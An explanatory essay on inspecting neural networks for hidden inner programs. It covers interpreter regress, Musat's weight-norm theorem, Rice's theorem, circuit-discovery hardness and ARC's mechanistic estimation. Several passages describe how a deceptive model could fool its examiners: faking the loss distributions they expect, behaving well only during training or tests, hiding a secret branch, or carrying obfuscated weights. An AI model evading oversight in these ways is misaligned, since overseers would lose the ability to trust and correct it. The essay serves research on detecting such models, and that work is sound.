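A hard limit on computation also limits how many interpreters can run inside one another. Suppose that each interpreter needs 20 of its own steps to carry out one step of the program it runs. With a budget of B steps and a cost of c per level, a program at level d gets B / c^d steps. For a budget of a million and a cost of 20, the result is:

| Levels of interpretation | Steps left for the innermost program |
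| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 125 |
| 4 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 0.3 |

The regress ends after four levels. The six steps left at the fourth are enough to run the four-step door program once. If the innermost program needs 1,000 steps to do anything useful, there is room for only two levels. Multiplying the budget by a billion raises the maximum only from 4 levels to 11. The slowdown at each level matters more, and an interpreter that needed two steps instead of 20 for each one it carried out would allow 19 levels. The factor of 20 is invented, and nobody has measured the equivalent for an interpreter that arose by itself in a network.

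The calculation applies only when each interpreter runs inside the previous one. If a program writes a successor and then stops, the successor can run on the same interpreter, so the steps required add up instead of multiplying. If 50,000 steps are available at the first level and each program takes 1,000 steps to write and run, 50 programs could run in succession. Cannell's networks that keep redesigning their own learning and Christiano's reasoner f that designs g could both work like this. An analyst would need to understand only one interpreter, but would have to analyse each new program that runs on it.

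Even a single level can hide a great deal, as in the door example.

### When the interpreter and its program can merge

If the inner program never changes, even the first level may be unnecessary. In 1971 the computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura described how to combine an interpreter with a fixed program to get a single program that does the same job directly. The technique is called partial evaluation. Write int(p, x) for the output when an interpreter runs program p on input x. Partial evaluation does in advance all the work that depends only on p, and leaves a direct program r such that

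r(x) = int(p, x) for every input x

On the four-instruction machine, the interpreter has to fetch each line, work out which instruction it contains, carry it out and find the next line. When the program is fixed, most of this work is the same on every run. Program B reduces to "output 1 if the code is 41,017, and otherwise 0", and program A reduces to "output 0". If a network contained the reduced version instead of a separate interpreter and program, an analyst would find the difference between A and B in its ordinary circuits, with no second level to interpret.

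An interpreter is more useful when programs vary. Suppose an interpreter takes 10,000 weights, and each program takes 100 weights as stored instructions or 300 as a direct circuit. N programs then need 10,000 + 100N weights with an interpreter and 300N with direct circuits, so the interpreter needs fewer weights once there are more than 50 programs. The case for an interpreter is stronger if the programs arrive in the input, because the network can't have a separate circuit for each one. This applies to a language model that has to follow unfamiliar instructions, while a network that plays one game by fixed rules has much less use for an interpreter.

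Gradient descent may not find the merged program, even though one exists. The merged program may also be hard to read, just as compiled software is usually harder to read than its source code. And the exec example shows that an interpreter can be worthwhile even for one fixed program, if only length counts and the program is much shorter in the interpreter's language.

### Small weights and short programs

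A recent theorem makes that exception relevant to neural networks. Developers often train with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step and so favours solutions with small weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that for certain networks the solution with the smallest weights is closely related to the shortest program.

Let K(f) be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Let θ be the list of a network's weights, and let δ be the spacing between the values that a weight can take. Then

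min Σ |θ_i|^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

The minimum is over all networks of the given kind that compute f. The power p is fixed and at least 1, and p = 2 corresponds to ordinary weight decay. The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit.

The logarithm comes from the positions of the non-zero weights. Specifying one position among a million takes about 20 bits, so a single non-zero weight can carry about 20 bits of information through its position alone. One half of the proof turns a network into a program by listing these positions. The other half turns any program into a network, which works in three stages:

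1. One large weight matrix stores the program as a pattern of zeros and δs.
2. Two counters move through the matrix and read out one entry on each pass through the network.
3. When the whole pattern is in the network's working memory, a fixed machine decodes it and runs it on the input.

This is an inner computer whose program is in its weights. The program never changes, so partial evaluation could in principle merge it with the machine. The construction keeps them separate because the theorem is only about the size of the weights, not running time. For a program of a million bits, the matrix has about 2,500 rows and columns, and the network needs more than six million passes to read it before running the first instruction.

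The theorem's assumptions are very different from the conditions of ordinary training. The network applies the same layer repeatedly with no time limit, and its memory grows by one position on every pass. Its weights have fixed precision, but its activations can be exact fractions. A language model that writes out its reasoning has something like the loop and the growing memory, but both are limited in practice.

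The result also concerns the limit of infinitely long programs, and the approach to that limit is slow. For a million-bit program, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights of size δ, while the matrix in the construction has about 375,000. The proof shows that a network with an interpreter can get close to the minimum, but not that every network with minimal weights contains an interpreter. A network with a different structure might do just as well.

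Musat states that the main results concern only the best possible solution and don't describe how training proceeds. No training method could reliably reach that solution for every function, because no algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. The link to short programs also seems not to hold for typical networks. Musat considers networks whose weights are drawn independently at random. As these networks get larger, either those with small total weight become vanishingly rare, or almost none of the networks ever output anything.

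Most current transformers don't loop within a forward pass. For networks without loops, Musat points to a 2025 result by Jacot that relates the smallest possible weights to the size of the smallest circuit that approximates a function. This makes Christiano's question about small circuits relevant again. A circuit can't reuse its gates, so an interpreter inside one needs more gates for every step it runs, and a slow inner program would make the network larger.

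## What testing and inspection can establish in principle

Favouring short or fast solutions doesn't reliably keep inner programs out of a trained network, so an analyst may have to check for them after training. A computer science theorem about the limits of checking programs doesn't rule this out for real networks, because it assumes unlimited time and memory. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required.

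### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. "Does this program ever open the door?" is one example.

Suppose a checker program always answered the door question correctly. Take any program Q and any input, and write a new program that runs Q on that input, ignores the result, and then opens the door. The new program opens the door exactly when Q stops on that input, so we could use the checker to find out whether Q stops. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such checker can exist.

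The four-instruction machine from earlier shows why the theorem doesn't apply to systems with limited memory. The machine can loop for ever, but what it does next depends only on the current line and the number in its register. A six-line program has 6 × 65,536 = 393,216 combinations of the two. A run of more than 393,216 steps must have repeated a combination, so it will never stop. An analyst could therefore settle any question about the program's outputs by running it on every code for a limited number of steps.

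Language models have limits on their computation and text length, so in principle someone could learn everything about a model's outputs by trying every input. In practice there are too many inputs to try, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different 20-token texts.

Rice's theorem also permits checkers that cannot decide every case. A tool can approve the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest, including some that are harmless. Programmers can help by writing in a restricted language or supplying a proof with the program, but trained networks rarely follow such restrictions or come with a proof.

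A search and a table of stored answers could give identical outputs, so whether a network contains a search isn't a question about its behaviour. Rice's theorem concerns only behaviour and therefore doesn't cover this question, although a similar proof shows that no checker can always determine whether a program will reach a particular line.

### What a complete check would cost

There might be a much faster method than trying every input. For some networks there almost certainly isn't, because neurons can do logic. Let x and y be 0 or 1, and let ReLU(z) be z or 0, whichever is larger. Then

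x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)

x OR y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

NOT x = 1 − x

A network made of these parts can compute any logical formula. Finding out whether any input makes it output 1 means finding out whether the formula has a solution. This problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check, but no known method settles every case in a time that grows only as a power of the formula's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Checking networks in general is NP-hard, which means it is at least as difficult as this problem.

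*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves similar results for the problems that interpretability researchers try to solve. It studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks that also form part of every standard transformer layer. One problem is to find a small circuit, meaning a few neurons that still produce the network's output when the analyst removes the others. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets of ten, which is too many to try them all.

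Here are some of the results:

| What the analyst wants to find | On given inputs | On every possible input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A small circuit that is enough to produce the output | NP-complete | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of activations that, when patched in, carry over another run's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
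| A few input values that fix the output, whatever the rest of the input is | NP-hard | Not applicable |
| A working circuit of any size, with one neuron known to be essential | Feasible | Open |

The problem in the top row is harder when it covers all inputs, because even checking a proposed circuit then takes a lot of computation. Keeping the network shallow doesn't remove the difficulty. The problem in the fourth row, which is the closest to verifying a network, is hard even with one hidden layer. For most of the problems in the table, Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out efficient methods for getting close to the best answer.

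In the door example, a circuit without the jump instruction fails only on 41,017, which shows why the two columns differ. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference helps explain "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches a network in the researchers' tests but fails elsewhere.

The task in the last row is feasible because the analyst asks for less. A simple method is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit works and needs that neuron, but many of the others may be unnecessary. One popular automated method similarly removes components whose loss makes little difference, which may be why it often finds useful circuits without finding the smallest ones.

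These worst-case results show that no efficient method works for every MLP, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that NP-complete problems have no efficient solution. A particular trained network could still be easy to analyse. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the work easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests they don't. Researchers could also translate the NP-complete problems into logical formulas, and programs for solving such formulas do well on many practical cases. An analyst seldom needs the smallest circuit anyway, since one with some unnecessary neurons can still reveal a hidden branch.

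### Whether hard inputs reveal an optimiser

One reader of Hubinger and colleagues' paper suggested an easier test that doesn't require examining the network's internals. Suppose developers train a network to find the x between 0 and 1 where a polynomial P(x) is highest. Some polynomials have one broad peak, while others have several peaks of nearly equal height. A network that relies on rules of thumb should do much worse on the second kind, while one that has learned to optimise should do about equally well on both.

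Failure on hard inputs is not clear evidence that a network uses heuristics rather than search, because searches can fail on hard inputs too. A network that compares 101 points spaced 0.01 apart will miss a peak that fits between two of them, which a network with excellent heuristics might find. The pattern of errors is probably better evidence than their number. If the network's answers are always multiples of 0.01, and its mistakes occur where a peak lies between two of those multiples, it's probably comparing a fixed list of points.

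A commenter proposed looking at the distribution of losses instead. If a network makes n attempts and keeps the best, its loss is the smallest of n numbers, which can have a recognisable distribution. Suppose the loss of a single attempt is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of ten attempts then has an average loss of about 0.09, but its loss exceeds 0.2 in about 11% of cases (0.8^10). If a network makes one better attempt, with a loss spread evenly between 0 and 0.18, its loss also averages about 0.09 but never exceeds 0.2.

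But this works only if the analyst knows how the losses of single attempts are distributed. If they follow an exponential distribution, the smallest of ten does too, so the network looks like one that makes a single, better attempt each time. The network might also select among its attempts by some other score, and so not always keep the one with the lowest loss. As the commenter pointed out, a deceptive optimiser that had information about the test could also produce whatever distribution its examiners expected.

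The size of a network can rule out some searches. One example is a search for the whole number k below n^0.7 that leaves the largest remainder when k² is divided by n. For n = 2^30, there are about two million candidates, so a network that checked them all in one forward pass would need room for about two million checks. If a much smaller network reliably gave the right answer, it would have to be using a shortcut.

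Even if these tests show that a network searches, they may not show what it searches for. If every polynomial in training was positive between 0 and 1, a network that maximises P(x) and one that maximises the size of P(x), ignoring its sign, will give the same answers. Harder polynomials that are also positive there won't separate them, but a simple one like P(x) = x − 0.8 will. The first network chooses x = 1, where P is 0.2, and the second chooses x = 0, where P is −0.8. An input, hard or easy, helps identify the objective only if the possible objectives lead to different answers on it. Someone also has to think of the alternative objective first, as with the red doors in the maze.

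### What researchers can read in a network today

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard for understanding a network. Researchers should be able to use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. By the predictive standard, someone who has correctly described an interpreter but not the program it runs hasn't understood the network.

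Reverse engineering a network can be divided into three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. Even the first step is difficult. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, so these obvious parts aren't the meaningful ones. Networks also use methods that people wouldn't expect. One small transformer learned to add numbers on a clock face (where 9 + 5 makes 2) with a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this method only after the network had learned it.

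A common way to find better parts is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features this way from models with billions of weights. But some features never activate, some are duplicates, and training with a different random seed can produce a different set.

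Another limitation of sparse autoencoders is that they learn from activations on sample inputs. If researchers trained one on the door machine using only ordinary codes, the training data would not include the activations that occur after the jump, and nothing in training would lead it to learn a feature for them. The dictionary could describe every ordinary run accurately and still leave out the branch that opens the door.

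Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field still had "considerable distance to cover" on most of its goals. In 2026 Barez and colleagues were unsure whether current mechanistic methods were suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly, such as a model that behaves well only during training. They also warned that partial understanding can give researchers false confidence. Mechanistic methods can reveal useful facts about a model, as the work on Sokoban did, but they can't yet show that a large model has no further behaviour to discover.

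### Why reading the finished weights might fail

Anyone who reads program B can find its secret code, 41,017, by subtracting the number in line 1 from 65,536. A more careful programmer could store only a scrambled version of the code, as websites do with passwords, and have the program open the door if the typed code scrambles to the same value. A reader would then see that a secret code exists but couldn't find it if it was long enough.

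Cryptographers have studied a much stronger way to hide what a program does, called indistinguishability obfuscation. It rewrites programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell which one a rewritten version came from. An obfuscated door program could hide even the existence of its second branch. Most cryptographers believe that such obfuscation is possible, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview of work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) whose author speaks only for himself. Ordinary mechanistic analysis would be hopeless on a network whose weights had been obfuscated this way.

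Gradient descent has no obvious reason to do anything so elaborate, so this argument is about the worst case. ARC takes it seriously because it wants a method that would work even on a model that training had shaped to fool its examiners. ARC hopes to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it is added to the weights. Similarly, someone who watched the programmer write program B would know about the secret code, however well someone scrambled the program afterwards.

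The record should include whatever the model learns about the world. Suppose a model finds a chemical that improves refrigerators but damages the ozone layer. People who don't know about the damage might approve its plan to use the chemical. If the record includes the damage, an estimate of the plan's consequences can account for it. This is close to Christiano's requirement that an overseer know whatever the model has learned.

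### Estimating behaviour without relying on samples

ARC plans to use this record to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The usual way to estimate a rate is to test random inputs, but this is useless for very rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how knowing the structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent things to go wrong, each with probability one in a million. The probability of all three is 10^−18, so an analyst would need about 10^18 random tests to see it happen. An analyst who knows about the three conditions can test them separately with about 3 million samples and multiply the estimated probabilities.

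Roughly, a "mechanistic" estimator works out a network's average output from its structure and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The matching sampling principle is the general hope that such an estimator can do at least as well as random sampling if it receives a suitable explanation of the network.

More exactly, let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where c is a context, such as a question about the network, and x is a random input. The estimator G receives the weights, an explanation π no longer than roughly the weights themselves, the context, and a tolerance ε. It may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error must satisfy

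average over c of (G − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])² ≤ ε² × average over c of Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]

The right-hand side is the error expected from 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator has to match 10,000 samples. The context prevents the explanation from simply containing the right answer, because a short explanation can't list the answers for every possible context.

The overview illustrates mechanistic estimation with the Liouville function λ(i), which is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate its average over the numbers up to 2^30, roughly a billion. Suppose we have checked only the numbers 1 to 8. Their values are +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1 and −1, which sum to −2. If we treated these eight as representative, we would estimate the average as −2/8 = −0.25.

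A mechanistic estimator starts with an expected average of zero, because even and odd numbers of factors should be about equally common. It also assumes that the values are uncorrelated, so the value at one number gives no information about the others. The eight checks then change only eight terms of the sum, and the estimate is −2/2^30, or about −0.000000002. The estimator may choose at random which numbers to check, as long as it doesn't assume that the unchecked values are similar to the checked ones.

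Either assumption could have been wrong. Mathematicians have proved that the average tends to zero, but not that the values are uncorrelated in the sense the estimator needs. ARC replies with the no-coincidence principle, under which there must be a structural reason if a heuristic prediction fails badly. Someone could then add that reason to the estimator's explanation.

For instance, a reversible circuit on 10 bits shuffles 1,024 possible states. If it behaved like a random shuffle, the chance that it left every state in place would be 1 in 1,024 factorial, or about 1 in 10^2,640. Someone who finds a large circuit that does leave them all in place can be confident that there is a reason, perhaps that its second half undoes its first. But it is unproven that the reason always has a short explanation that an estimator could use.

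### Where mechanistic estimation works so far

The best results are for MLPs with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses a description of how the activations vary instead of test inputs. The description consists of the activations' averages, how they vary together, and higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve. The method calculates how each layer changes this description, from the input through to the output.

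Calculating a neuron's average output from its formula can be more accurate than estimating it from samples. If the input z follows a standard bell curve, the average of ReLU(z) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random values of z would typically be off by about 0.006.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks with a fixed number of layers, their best method is about n times faster than sampling, where n is the number of neurons per layer. The proof applies at high accuracy to sufficiently wide networks with a restricted class of activation functions. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the improvement was roughly 1,000-fold with two hidden layers and 10- to 100-fold with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

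Wu and colleagues also tested rare events. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* uses the example of a lock that opens to only one combination to show that a guess of zero is very accurate for such events in absolute terms. For the 16-bit door, that guess is wrong by only 0.000015, but it implies that the door never opens. A useful estimate therefore has to be accurate relative to the true probability. With as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, they estimated probabilities of around two in a million to within 30%, although a sample of that size would almost never include such events.

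These networks were untrained, however. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to copy another one, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than the ordinary method, perhaps because the guarantees apply only while the weights are random. *Low probability estimation*, a FAR.AI page about research by ARC's Jacob Hilton, describes an earlier experiment with trained transformers of one to four layers. Methods that used the network's internals beat simple random sampling, but more sophisticated sampling methods, which didn't use the internals, did better still.

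According to the overview, ARC doesn't have a single non-trivial case in which it fully understands how to find structure in a network and give that structure to an estimator. The author thinks finding good toy examples would be "a huge win" and continuing to fail would be "a huge red flag". One idea is to describe a network by how it was trained. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned without human games, so the rules, the training algorithm and a random seed describe it completely. Running that description means repeating the whole training, so the estimator might also need longer descriptions that run faster.

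ARC also lacks a developed method for real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. The author thinks samples are an acceptable way to learn about these inputs, because training has optimised the model to look good but nothing has optimised the world to do so. It is unclear what behaviour the estimator should count as good or bad. Finally, ARC would like to detect when a model produces a good result for the wrong reasons, but the author can't explain how that would work and doubts that any of his colleagues can.

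### Whether an estimate avoids the second interpretation

If ARC's plan succeeded, nobody would have to read the inner program. Given the door machine, its stored program and the fact that every code is equally likely, a perfect estimator would return 0 for program A and 1/65,536 for program B, without anyone having to find line 5 or know that the program controlled a door. ARC expects real explanations to be as long as the network and perhaps just as unreadable, because only an algorithm has to use them.

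The estimator must still account for the inner program, because the four instructions alone don't distinguish A from B. Either the explanation has to cover that program too, or the estimator has to work out the program's effects as it runs. The second analysis still takes place, but an algorithm does it instead of a person.

Recording the training could provide what the estimator needs if training wrote the program into the weights. It would help less if the program came from the input or the network assembled it during a run, because training never produced that program. ARC does treat a network that encodes a universal machine as a special case of its principle. One could let the context c be the program and ask for the program's average output.

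But the principle only limits the average error over random contexts. Suppose every output is 0 or 1, one program in a million always outputs 1 when it should output 0, and the estimator returns 0 for that program. This mistake adds 0.000001 to the average squared error. If the average variance is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, the permitted error is ten times as large. The estimator could therefore satisfy the principle and still be completely wrong about the one harmful program. ARC's proposed training scheme would reduce this danger by also searching for kinds of input that make the estimated rate of catastrophe as high as possible, but the search could miss the program if the estimator returned 0 for it.

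Mechanistic estimation has a clearer advantage against an inner reasoner that recognises tests and behaves well during them. A mechanistic estimator wouldn't use that good behaviour as evidence about other situations. To estimate what the reasoner would do elsewhere, the estimator would need an explanation of the reasoner itself, and ARC doesn't yet know how to find such explanations in trained networks.
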